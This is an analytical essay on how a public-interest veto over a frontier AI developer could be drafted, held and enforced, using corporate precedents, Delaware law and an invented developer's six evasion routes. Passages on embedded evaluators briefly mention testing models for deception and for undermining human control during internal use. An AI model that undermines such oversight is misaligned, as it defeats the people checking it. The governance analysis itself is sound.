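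A passive fund reduces the conflict of interest by giving up control, so it cannot also provide a veto. It would make more sense for the fund to hold non-voting shares and for a body with no financial interest in the developer to hold the veto, but none of the 2026 proposals does this.

Critics on the right and the left also expect favouritism. The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* calls the American approach to state ownership ad hoc, opaque and a form of corporate capture. Supporters reply that a government that subsidises a company should share in the gains. *America Incorporated* (2025), from the foreign policy institute FPRI, makes this case but accepts that ad hoc management cannot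 last and favours a dedicated fund. Its argument fits Intel better than AI developers, which have relied mainly on private money. Sanders instead argues that the public is owed a share because developers trained their models on humanity's collective work.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* predicts that government directors would hold back innovation and warns that putting them on the boards of rival firms could help those firms coordinate. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competitors, but the commission would still choose directors at all of them. Other critics quoted in The Center Square think companies would move abroad. The tax clauses would make it harder for existing companies to leave but would not stop investors from funding new ones elsewhere.

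The bill would make it more expensive to raise money, because a company would have to give the fund one share for every share it sold. This would apply to harmless robotics companies as well as dangerous AI developers. People who want a veto for safety reasons accept some delay, but they want it for particular models, and owning half of the whole industry is a very imprecise way to get that.

Finally, some critics doubt that ownership is needed. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM.", as Axios reports. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Sanders's office answers the financial worry by pointing out that the government could not lose money on shares it got for free. That does not answer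 the worry about regulation, because owning the shares could still make the government reluctant to restrain the companies.

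## What a veto over an AI developer would have to cover, and how it could be enforced

Governments, trusts and lenders have already tried most of the parts a veto over an AI developer would need. The table compares eleven of their arrangements on the questions that matter for any veto.

| Arrangement | Holder | Anchor | Trigger | What the holder can see | Time to act | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
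| Britoil | British minister | Articles | A bid for control | Public bids | Any time after a bid | Enough votes to replace the board |
| BAA | British minister | Articles, approved under a statute | Giving up an airport; a stake above 15% | Requests for consent | Before the deal | Untested |
| Belgian gas companies | Energy minister | Royal decree | Selling pipelines; board decisions against energy policy | Notices; two boardroom representatives | 21 days, or up to 12 working days for board decisions | Minister can annul board decisions |
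| Portugal Telecom | Government | Articles | Certain decisions, including the sale of Vivo | Shareholder meetings | Used on the day of the vote | Untested |
| Volkswagen | Lower Saxony | Statute and a fifth of the votes | Resolutions that need 80% | Shareholder meetings | At the vote | The resolution fails |
| US Steel | President, later two departments | Charter and security agreement | Listed acts, such as closing a plant | One board seat | Before the act | The act is void |
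| Austal | Australian government | Rights over one subsidiary | Change of control | Information rights | After control changes | Option to buy the subsidiary |
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors | Merger agreement | Chief executive's use of the brand | Board membership | No standstill | Few rights to sue |
| J.Crew | Lenders | Loan agreement | Transfers above set limits | Company reports | None for permitted transfers | Lawsuit, which most lenders settled |
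| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Charter, contract and agreement with California | Sale, charter change, unsafe release | Whatever its committee asks for | 21 days for California to review | Attorneys general can sue |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Charter | None, but it elects most directors | Notice before some transfers | Before the board decides | Trust can replace directors |

US Steel's charter has the toughest consequence for a breach, the Belgian decree has the clearest deadlines, and OpenAI's committee is the only veto holder that can stop a model's release, but nobody has combined the three. Most of the other veto triggers are events that outsiders would hear about anyway, such as a takeover bid, and an AI developer could do a lot of harm without any such event.

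### Six ways round a veto on "a sale of the company"

In an invented example, Northmere is a Delaware developer whose charter forbids "a sale of the company" without a trust's consent. Its best model can break into computer systems without human help. Bexcel, a cloud company, wants the model, but the trust would refuse a merger because Bexcel's security is poor. Northmere's managers want Bexcel's money, so they look for a deal that isn't a sale of the company.

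They could start by licensing the weights to an affiliate. Northmere's shareholders set up a sister company, Northmere gives it a licence and a copy of the weights, and Bexcel buys the sister. Nobody has bought Northmere, which still owns everything it owned before. The clause therefore has to follow the weights:

> Nobody may receive a copy of a covered model's weights, or access that would let them copy or alter the weights, without the trust's consent. This applies to sales, licences, loans, pledges and gifts, including those between companies in the same group.

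Customers who only send questions to the model never hold its weights, so Northmere can carry on its ordinary business.

Northmere could also train its next model in a new subsidiary and sell part of that subsidiary to Bexcel. The charter binds only the parent, which never owned the new weights. PetSmart released Chewy from a loan guarantee by giving away a fifth of its shares, so this clause should not depend on who owns the subsidiary:

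> Before Northmere gives another company weights, code, training data, computing capacity or staff to train a model, that company must adopt these terms in its own charter. The company stays bound even if Northmere later sells its shares in it.

Bexcel could simply hire Northmere's researchers, as Microsoft hired Inflection's. A clause can govern only what Northmere itself does:

> If one company offers jobs to more than a tenth of Northmere's researchers within 60 days, Northmere must tell the trust within two days. For a year afterwards, Northmere needs the trust's consent to license technology to that company, waive claims against it or pay Northmere's money out to shareholders.

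The figures are only illustrative, and this is the weakest of the six clauses, because Bexcel would still get the people.

A subtler route is distillation, which means training a new model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of an existing one. The new model can keep much of the original's ability with far less computing power. If the charter named Northmere's current model, or covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, the distilled copy would fall outside it. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Sanders's bill has the same weakness. The definition needs to depend on what a model can do and where it came from:

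> A covered model is any model that reaches the danger level in the published tests. A model trained from a covered model's weights, or mainly on its answers, is also covered until tests show that it falls below that level.

The second sentence makes Northmere responsible for testing. It doesn't apply to outsiders who distil the model by buying access and collecting its answers, so Northmere would have to detect and block them itself.

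Northmere could also reincorporate elsewhere. The Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* lets two companies merge into one, so Northmere could merge into an empty company whose charter has no veto. It could also move its legal home to another country. The charters of US Steel and OpenAI already guard against some versions of this, and Northmere's could do the same:

> Northmere may not merge, convert, dissolve or move its legal home without the trust's consent, whatever legal method it uses, unless the resulting company has already adopted these terms.

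Finally, Northmere could keep the model and use it only internally, to write its software, design its next model and run thousands of agents on its own network. It has not sold, licensed or released anything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control arise at this stage, often long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. The clause must therefore begin before release:

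> Northmere may not use a covered model for its own work, outside an isolated test environment, until independent evaluators have reported on it and the trust has had time to object.

The drafters could add a general rule that treats a series of planned steps as one transaction. It would have covered J.Crew's transfer, in which each step was permitted by itself. But it is harder to predict how a general rule will apply than a list, and investors would worry that it covered ordinary reorganisations, so it works better as a backstop to the specific clauses.

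### Why "substantially all" is too narrow

Northmere's lawyers might suggest borrowing Delaware's test for asset sales, under which shareholders must approve a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. Judges look at how much of the company is being sold and whether the sale changes the nature of the company. Faegre Drinker (2022), a law firm's guide, quotes the requirement that the assets be "quantitatively vital" to the company's operation.

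Delaware Court of Chancery's *Altieri v. Alexy*, a 2023 ruling, shows how much a company can sell without a vote. The cybersecurity company Mandiant sold its FireEye business for $1.2 billion. FireEye had produced 57% of Mandiant's revenue the year before, and Mandiant's share price fell by almost 18% after the announcement. Chancellor McCormick held that shareholders had no right to vote, because the price was only about 38% of the company's assets and Mandiant was still a cybersecurity company afterwards. She compared the sale with earlier cases:

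| Case | What the company sold or planned to sell | Share of the company | Vote needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B.S.F.* | Its only substantial source of income | 75% of assets | Yes |
| *Thorpe* | A pipeline services business | 68% of assets | Yes |
| *Winston* | Real estate | 60% of net assets | Arguable |
| *Katz* | A steel drum business | 51% of remaining assets, 45% of sales | Yes, because the company was switching to plastic drums |
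| *Hollinger* | The Telegraph newspapers | 56–57% of asset value | No |
| *Altieri* | FireEye | About 38% of assets | No |

In *Hollinger*, the court suggested "essentially everything" as a fair equivalent of "substantially all". *Winston* concerned a shareholder's right to convert shares, which used the same phrase, and the court decided only that the claim could go ahead.

An AI developer would rarely meet this test. Northmere would still be an AI developer after it licensed its best model to Bexcel, just as Mandiant was still a cybersecurity company. Northmere would keep all its assets under a non-exclusive licence, so the percentage sold would be close to zero. The test also measures commercial value rather than danger, like the limits in J.Crew's loan agreement.

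Legislators and judges have closed some gaps. The rule that counts a wholly owned subsidiary's assets as its parent's came after *Hollinger*, according to Potter Anderson's *Clarity or Confusion*. Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court refused to exempt insolvent companies from the shareholder vote. Neither would help the trust, because the vote belongs to the shareholders, who stand to profit from the deal.

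### What the Moelis case means for a contractual veto

If Northmere's shareholders would not put the six clauses in the charter, its board could agree to them in a contract. Delaware amended its law in 2024 to expressly permit such contracts, in response to the ruling against Ken Moelis's consent rights. The official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) sets out several conditions for them.

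The other party must be a current or prospective stockholder, or a beneficial owner of stock, and must give the company something in return. The trust could presumably buy one share and promise, for example, to review requests within a fixed time. The company could still use its general power to make contracts to reach an agreement with a government agency that owned no stock, but the new rule would not expressly protect that agreement.

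The amendment allows remedies only against the company, so the trust could not use it to sue a director who voted to break the contract. Directors also still owe their ordinary duties to the company and its stockholders, and a court may refuse to enforce the contract if signing or performing it would breach those duties. Northmere's directors could argue that turning down billions of dollars from Bexcel would breach them. That argument should be weaker at a public benefit corporation, whose directors may give weight to the public benefit.

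Zeberkiewicz (2024), a lawyer who helped draft the change, points out in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* that a contract cannot let a stockholder carry out a corporate act alone, but a charter can. This limit matters less for a veto than for a right to force a merger, because a veto holder only needs the company to do nothing. But if Northmere goes ahead anyway, a contract gives the trust a claim for breach, whereas a charter can make the forbidden act void.

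The Moelis appeal makes an old contractual veto harder to attack as a whole, although a shareholder could presumably still challenge a particular use of it. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that Moelis's rights were voidable rather than void, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. The judges also treated the signing as a single event and rejected the argument that the agreement was a continuing wrong. The plaintiff waited nine years to sue, six years past the comparable time limit, which implies a limit of about three years.

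A contractual veto can also be weakened without a lawsuit. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, investors from before the insurance broker BRP's stock market listing had the right to approve certain decisions. BRP later agreed with the majority holder that it could act without the investors' approval if its independent directors unanimously decided, in good faith, that this was best for the company and its stockholders. A similar side agreement at Northmere would let the directors override the trust's veto whenever they agreed among themselves.

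Some academics think the 2024 amendment went too far. *The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that Delaware should not give the board's power to outsiders without rethinking the law. It suggests the court could instead have given Moelis the duties of a company director when he used his veto. That might be sensible for a founder, but it would defeat the purpose of a public-interest veto if the trust holding it had to put the company's long-term value first.

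### Binding subsidiaries, successors and licensees

Northmere can promise to make its subsidiaries obey the veto, but it can't keep that promise for a subsidiary it no longer controls. A safer method is to give the trust a special share in every subsidiary that holds covered weights. The trust's rights would then survive a change of parent company, as the Australian government's rights over Austal's subsidiary would.

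A licensee is bound only by what it signs, so each licence should forbid further copying, require the same terms in any sublicence and end automatically on breach. It should also name the trust as a party that can sue. Otherwise only Northmere, which wanted the deal, could enforce the limits. The Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case for a similar reason.

Buyers may say that they didn't know about the veto. The Delaware Code's *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure* protects buyers in one related situation, the transfer of assets that secure a loan. Such a transfer can stand even if the assets were worth more than the debt, as long as the buyer paid value and acted in good faith, though a court can still block it beforehand. The trust should therefore publish its rights in the charter and repeat them in every licence, so that no buyer can plausibly claim ignorance.

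A contract also has to bind a developer that tries to leave it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) warn that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to a country the contract does not cover. They want the contract to settle in advance what happens in each case. For example, Northmere might have to give a year's notice and keep existing models under the veto permanently.

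### What the holder can see

The trust can't object to a transfer or training run it never hears about. Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access similar to its staff's, are the most promising source of this information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started working this way. Anthropic also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

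METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms.

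Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That reason was fair, but readers must now take much of the assessment on trust. A veto holder needs a separate, confidential report with nothing removed, and evaluators need permission to write it.

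OpenAI's evaluators have less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

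Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definite finding. Apollo secured the right to explain those limits publicly, so readers will at least know what it could not check. A veto would need permanent evaluators, since a developer could wait out a six-week visit.

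### Standstills and constantly changing models

Speed matters more for model weights than for anything the earlier vetoes protected. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in less than 15 minutes. The trust therefore needs a standstill, a period in which Northmere may not act after giving notice, and the period should start only when the notice is complete.

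The drafters also have to decide what happens if the trust does not respond. In Belgium, a suspended board decision became final if the minister did not respond, which protected the companies from slow officials. That rule would suit a model that Northmere runs on its own computers and can switch off later. For publishing weights or sending them to a partner, no response should count as refusal, because a late objection could not undo either step.

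A developer may change a model every few weeks by training it further, giving it new tools or loosening its safeguards. If the trust had to approve every change, it would soon approve them without examining them. But if it had to approve only new models, Northmere could avoid the veto by calling its next model an update.

The trust could approve a range of abilities and uses, and let Northmere make changes within that range as long as it logs them. A new review would start when a model crosses a test threshold, gains a listed kind of access, such as control of other computers, or loses a safeguard. Northmere should measure each change against the last version the trust reviewed. Suppose a 5% rise in a test score triggers a review and each update raises the score by 4%. If each update were compared only with the one before, ten updates would raise the score by 48% without any review. Comparing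 each update with the last reviewed version would trigger a review at the second update.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish two figures for each generation of models: how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They also want developers to state in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next step. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A 21-day standstill would have expired before anyone knew of a reason to object. Time limits should therefore restart when serious new evidence appears.

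### Has anybody used the stop?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an untested power to stop a developer is "a claim, not a fact". They would accept a developer's answer about who can say no only if it gave a named person, a date, and a number that others can check. The answer would also have to describe a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has used or tested one. By their test, embedded evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop a developer.

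Few of the vetoes in the table would pass. OpenAI's committee has delayed releases, but no one resisted. The American government threatened to use its rights over US Steel and got its way without having to enforce them. Anthropic's trust has not publicly opposed management.

Northmere and its trust could run a drill twice a year. The trust would order, without warning, a halt to a real but unimportant training run, and evaluators would record how long the run took to stop, whether copies kept running elsewhere, and whether engineers knew whose order to follow. A drill would reveal practical faults, such as an out-of-date phone number or an automatic system that restarts the run, but it would not show whether Northmere's managers would obey when billions of dollars were at stake.

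Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops may mean that the developer's own controls are weak. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. But their standard is easy to apply, and a veto holder that could not meet it would learn something useful.

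### Remedies that can still change the outcome

If Northmere ignores the trust, the first remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop. The Ben & Jerry's board could not get one because it failed to show that the sale would cause harm that money could not repair. The charter or contract should therefore state that any unauthorised transfer of weights would cause such harm. That statement would help, though it would not bind a judge.

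Ordinary damages would be nearly worthless to the trust because they compensate for losses, and the trust loses no money when Northmere shares a dangerous model.

A court can unwind a purchase of shares by ordering their return. It can also cancel a licence to use model weights and order the licensee to delete them, but it can't easily confirm that no copy remains. Unwinding works best when the recipient is a large company with auditors, local assets and a reputation to protect.

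An option to buy, like the one the Australian government has at Austal, would let a public body take over the subsidiary that holds the weights. The public body would need to have money and computing power ready, and to act before the new owner got access to the weights. The price formula should exclude any value that Northmere created by breaking the rules, so that the public doesn't pay for the breach.

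Shared custody would make some breaches physically difficult. Northmere could encrypt its weights and divide the key among itself, the trust and a third party, so that any two of the three could unlock them. Northmere could then not send Bexcel a usable copy on its own. However, computers must decrypt the weights to run the model, so an insider might copy them from a working machine unless special hardware prevented it. Northmere could also train a new model and never hand over its key. Key holders would become targets for thieves. A two-of-three rule is safer than requiring everyone's agreement, because one unavailable key holder could otherwise shut down a business that people depend on.

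Cloud providers could also enforce the veto, because many developers rent their computers. A provider could refuse to start a very large training run, or to move covered weights to another customer's account, without proof of the trust's consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues want cloud companies, insurers and investors to make supervision a condition of doing business. But some providers own shares in the developers they serve, or compete with them, so voluntary checks might be weakest in the most important cases. A statute could require every provider to check for consent, although a developer with its own data centres would need a separate rule.

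### How large a fine would have to be

A fine deters a company only if the expected cost of breaking the rule exceeds the expected gain. Suppose Northmere would earn *G* from a forbidden licence and keep the money even if caught. If the chance of detection is *p* and the fine is *F*, the expected fine is *p* × *F*, which exceeds *G* only if *F* is greater than *G* ÷ *p*.

If Bexcel offers Northmere $500 million and the chance of detection is one in four, the fine must exceed $2 billion to outweigh the offer. A $1 billion fine would have an expected cost of only $250 million, leaving Northmere with an expected gain of $250 million.

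| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters a $500 million gain |
|---|---|
| 80% | $625 million |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $10 billion |

Better information can therefore substitute for larger fines. If evaluators raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the necessary fine would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. Delay raises the necessary fine. If Northmere paid five years after the breach and discounted future payments at 10% a year, the $2 billion fine would have to be about $3.2 billion to deter it equally well.

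The calculation assumes that Northmere can pay and that the people who decide bear the cost. A company worth $3 billion can't pay a $5 billion fine, and a manager who leaves with a bonus may not care how much the company loses. The law could recover bonuses or hold named managers personally responsible, though managers who fear ruin may become too cautious or hide their mistakes.

A trust probably could not write such fines into its contract, because courts generally refuse to enforce penalties far above the likely loss. Zeberkiewicz explains that the 2024 Delaware amendments removed that obstacle for merger agreements. A legislature could do the same for vetoes, but the more obvious route is a statute that lets a regulator impose the fine.

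### Why nobody can recall released weights

Even a perfectly calculated fine can't undo the publication of a model's weights. A carmaker can recall faulty cars because each car has an owner and a serial number, and the owner usually wants it repaired. Anyone can make exact copies of published weights without telling the developer, and the people most likely to misuse them have the least reason to delete them.

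A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, add a filter or ban a user. Once people have the weights, they can run the model on computers the developer doesn't know about and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A court could order websites to take the weights down, and many would comply, which would make the model harder to find. But anyone who still had a copy could share it again.

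## Who could hold the veto, and how it could be changed

Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, so whoever holds a veto may get only one chance to decide well. Ministers, agencies and trusts already hold powers of this kind, and some researchers want the public more directly involved. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommended democratic oversight of AI development as one alternative to publishing weights. The most direct way to involve the public would be to give the veto to a body chosen by election or, like a jury, by lot.

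### Four possible holders

| | Minister | Independent agency | Purpose trust | Body chosen by lot or election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Head of government | Ministers or a president, usually for fixed terms | The company at first, then the company or the trustees | Chance, or voters |
| Who pays it | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | Usually the company | Taxpayers, or a levy |
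| Who can sue it | The company and others a decision affects | The same | A named enforcer, often the company or its shareholders | Whoever the founding statute allows |
| Likeliest way to capture or misuse it | Trading consent for political gains | Dependence on industry staff and information; ministers replacing its head | Friendly appointments; money that runs out | Advisers who steer the members; campaign money |

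A minister can decide within hours, sees intelligence reports and answers to voters, but also has competing goals. Nigel Lawson gave up Britoil's independence in exchange for promises from BP, and US Steel's charter gives its veto to Donald Trump by name. A government can also gradually become dependent on an industry. According to Schneier on Security, Norway's government owns so much of its oil industry that it has held back on climate policy. A minister with a veto but no shares would be less dependent, though any government that wants its country to lead in AI has a reason not to use the veto.

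Courts' power to restrain ministers varies widely. EU judges expect reasons they can review, while American judges cannot question a president's security findings about foreign purchases.

An independent agency has professional staff and can build a record of consistent decisions, but its independence still depends on politicians. In January 2025 British ministers, wanting more help with economic growth, replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority and installed a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair. An agency that oversees frontier AI would also have to hire people who have worked for the developers or hope to. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a new oversight unit, lists capture by established companies among the risks the unit would face. The remedies it proposes include cooling-off periods before staff move between the unit and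 the industry, panels that represent several interests, and technical experts on the unit's own payroll.

How an agency is funded can affect its independence more than how its officials are appointed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outside checkers should not be paid by the organisation they check or answer to it. A levy on developers, set by a formula in statute, comes close to meeting this standard because no developer can withhold payment.

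People chosen by lot have no career to protect, and lobbyists can't cultivate them years in advance. But they would have to learn quickly from briefings written by others, and some of the evidence would be secret. An elected body would have more time and a clearer mandate, but a developer worth a trillion dollars could finance its members' campaigns. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the communities most harmed by military AI hold vetoes over its use, with the same decision-making power as technical experts. Predefined triggers, collective decisions and a right of appeal would limit the veto.

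A citizens' body seems better suited to deciding which harms justify a veto than to deciding within two days whether to block a transfer of model weights. It could set the criteria every few years and leave an agency or trust to apply them.

### Meta's trust: money that the company cannot take back

Meta created a Delaware purpose trust in October 2019 to pay for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust agreement, attached to the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), is irrevocable, so Meta cannot withdraw what it has given. Unless Meta agrees otherwise, the money stays in a US government money market fund, which keeps it safe but limits its returns.

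Almost nothing obliges Meta to give more money. The corporate trustee, a bank, may recommend extra funding, but Meta may ignore the recommendation "in its sole and absolute discretion". The board's position therefore weakens as the money runs down, and everyone involved knows that Meta could provide more.

Meta also appoints the three to eleven individual trustees. Each earns $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and the chair earns $220,000. Around the end of a trustee's first two years, and of each three-year term after that, Meta may, without giving a reason, tell the trustee to resign. A trustee who wants another term therefore has some reason to keep Meta happy. The agreement partly makes up for this by placing the trustees between Meta and the board. Meta cannot appoint a sitting board member as a trustee, and the trustees, not Meta, decide whether a board member stays. Lawsuits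 against trustees go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where a plaintiff must prove bad faith or reckless indifference by clear and convincing evidence.

The board is still willing to address its funder in public. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement prompted by Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence about how a trust overseeing AI would fare, because Meta loses little from a ruling on one post. A trust that delayed a model worth billions would give its funder a much stronger reason to let the money run out or pick more agreeable trustees.

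A large enough endowment would remove the first of those temptations. If a veto holder spent $20 million a year on staff and evaluators, and its investments earned 4% a year above inflation, a $500 million gift would last indefinitely, while a $100 million gift would run out in less than six years. The larger gift is less than 0.5% of what Anthropic expected to raise around its listing. The developer should pay before it first needs consent, when neither side knows which decisions the holder will refuse.

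### KPN: a foundation that used its power

The Dutch state lost its special share in the telephone company KPN in 2006, the year the European Court of Justice ruled against it, but a private body, Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, kept a similar power. The foundation dates from KPN's privatisation in 1994 and exists to protect the company from influences that might threaten its "continuity, independence or identity". A Dutch foundation has no owners, which makes it the nearest Dutch equivalent of a purpose trust.

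The foundation held an option rather than an ordinary veto. Its 1994 contract, *Option Agreement Preference Shares B*, let it demand new voting shares from KPN, up to one fewer than all the shares already issued. It could therefore take just under half the votes whenever it chose, paying only a quarter of the shares' face value.

On 9 August 2013 the Mexican company América Móvil, Latin America's biggest telecoms group, announced a bid for KPN at €2.40 a share. DutchNews' *América Móvil drops efforts to take over KPN* (2013) put the value of the deal at €7.2 billion. The foundation responded in stages, most of which appear in its *Press releases*:

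1. On 13 August it expressed concern about América Móvil's intentions.
2. On 29 August it used the option and received 4,258,098,272 shares, with almost 50% of the votes.
3. In September it hired Rabobank and Rothschild as financial advisers.
4. In October América Móvil withdrew the bid.
5. On 10 November the foundation asked KPN to call a shareholder meeting to cancel its shares.
6. Shareholders agreed on 10 January 2014, and KPN (2014) announced the cancellation on 21 March.

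The foundation stopped a €7.2 billion bid within weeks, without a fortune of its own. It paid one cent for each share, a quarter of the four-cent face value, or about €42.6 million in total. It had arranged finance for this in advance, and KPN returned the money when it cancelled the shares.

On 29 August, the foundation (Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN, 2013) complained that América Móvil had deliberately chosen a hostile approach by bidding before negotiating with KPN. The foundation wanted talks with KPN and the Dutch government about jobs, strategy and infrastructure, including how to enforce the resulting promises. Blenkinsop (2013), in *Mexican telecoms invader comes up against Dutch fortress*, reported that the foundation's move forced América Móvil to negotiate, and that many Dutch companies have such foundations.

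América Móvil dropped its bid for KPN because it needed more than half the votes, which it said the foundation had obstructed "to the detriment of KPN shareholders" (Meyer 2013, *América Móvil backs away from KPN bid*). The offer was about 35% above KPN's average share price over the previous 30 trading days, so shareholders who wanted to sell lost that gain because of people they had not chosen.

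The foundation's restraint is as useful a precedent as its speed. Under its *Policy of the Foundation*, it uses its votes for only a limited period, barring exceptional circumstances, because it thinks KPN's managers should not ignore a change in the balance of power among shareholders for long. It asked to give up its power within three months of using it, and held the shares for less than seven months.

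Two features would have to change for an AI developer. Either side could end the option agreement on three months' notice before the foundation used it. KPN's managers had little reason to end it, since the foundation protected the company from outsiders. A trust that could block the managers' own decisions would not be safe with such a clause. The foundation's members also come from the same corporate world as the company they oversee. Its *Board of the Foundation* lists the chair as A.P. Aris, who sits on the supervisory boards of Randstad, Rabobank and ASML. Such people understand takeovers well, but an AI trust made up entirely of company directors might see a costly delay much as the developer does.

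### Should it take one holder or two?

Two bodies, such as a state and a trust, could each hold a veto over the same developer. The rules could let either block a decision alone or require both to object. The choice depends on how often each holder would block a harmless decision and how often it would let a harmful one through.

Suppose the state wrongly blocks 20% of harmless decisions and misses 30% of harmful ones, while the trust wrongly blocks 10% and misses 20%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that, for example, the trust is equally likely to miss a harmful decision whether or not the state misses it.

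If both must object to block a decision, they block a harmless one only when both are wrong, 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. Both catch a harmful one 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, so 44% get through. If either can block a decision alone, a harmless one goes through only when both approve it, 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, so 28% are blocked. A harmful one gets through only when both miss it, 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time.

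The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 requests, of which 950 are harmless and 50 harmful.

| Rule | Harmless decisions blocked | Harmful decisions missed | Harmless blocked, of 950 | Harmful missed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State alone | 20% | 30% | 190 | 15 |
| Trust alone | 10% | 20% | 95 | 10 |
| Both must object | 2% | 44% | 19 | 22 |
| Either may block | 28% | 6% | 266 | 3 |

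Letting either holder block a decision stops seven more harmful decisions than the trust alone would, but also blocks 171 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if one harmful decision does more damage than wrongly blocking about 24 harmless ones. Requiring both holders to object is better than the trust alone only if a harmful decision does less damage than wrongly blocking about six. The same veto can use different rules for different decisions. Publishing a dangerous model's weights could easily do thousands of times more damage than wrongly blocking a harmless decision, which favours letting either holder block. For a routine reorganisation, requiring both to object may be better.

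Independence is a strong assumption. A state and a trust might read the same evaluators' report, and a developer that misled the evaluators would mislead both. If ρ is the correlation between the two holders' misses, the chance that both miss a harmful decision is:

0.3 × 0.2 + ρ × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8)

This gives 6% when ρ is zero and about 15% when ρ is 0.5. If the mistakes overlap as much as possible, the either-may-block rule misses 20% of harmful decisions, the same as the trust alone, and still blocks 20% of harmless ones, so the second holder adds only delay. Correlation can help when both holders must object, because they catch more of the same harmful decisions. At full overlap, that rule misses 30% of harmful decisions instead of 44%, though it wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones instead of 2%.

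Giving the veto holders separate evaluators, choosing holders with different expertise, and having them vote before they confer would each reduce the overlap. Requiring each holder to give its own reasons would also reduce it, because a holder who expects somebody else to check may look less carefully.

Three holders can do better than two. Suppose a citizens' panel wrongly blocks 15% of harmless decisions and misses 25% of harmful ones, and any two of the three holders can block a decision. If their mistakes are independent, this rule blocks about 6% of harmless decisions and misses about 16% of harmful ones. Both rates are lower than the trust's, although the panel and the state are each less accurate than the trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses similar voting rules for AI chips that would enforce terms agreed among governments.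 It also considers letting any one approver stop everything, on the grounds that AI development affecting all of humanity should perhaps require every major party's consent.

### Who may change the veto

A supermajority rule protects a veto only if the people who value the veto have enough votes to block its removal. If removing it would make every shareholder richer, a 75% or even a 90% threshold may do little to prevent it. J.Crew's dissenting lenders could not undo the settlement that most of the others accepted. A supermajority rule works better when it requires votes from people with different interests, as Anthropic's apparently does by giving its employees a separate vote.

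Requiring the holder's consent to amendments is stronger, but it gives the company a reason to influence or replace the holder. Amending Meta's trust agreement requires the consent of the individual trustees, the corporate trustee and Meta. Meta can't rewrite it alone, but it can wait for the trustees' terms to end and appoint people who will agree. The amendment rule is therefore only as strong as the appointment rule, and both should require the same level of consent.

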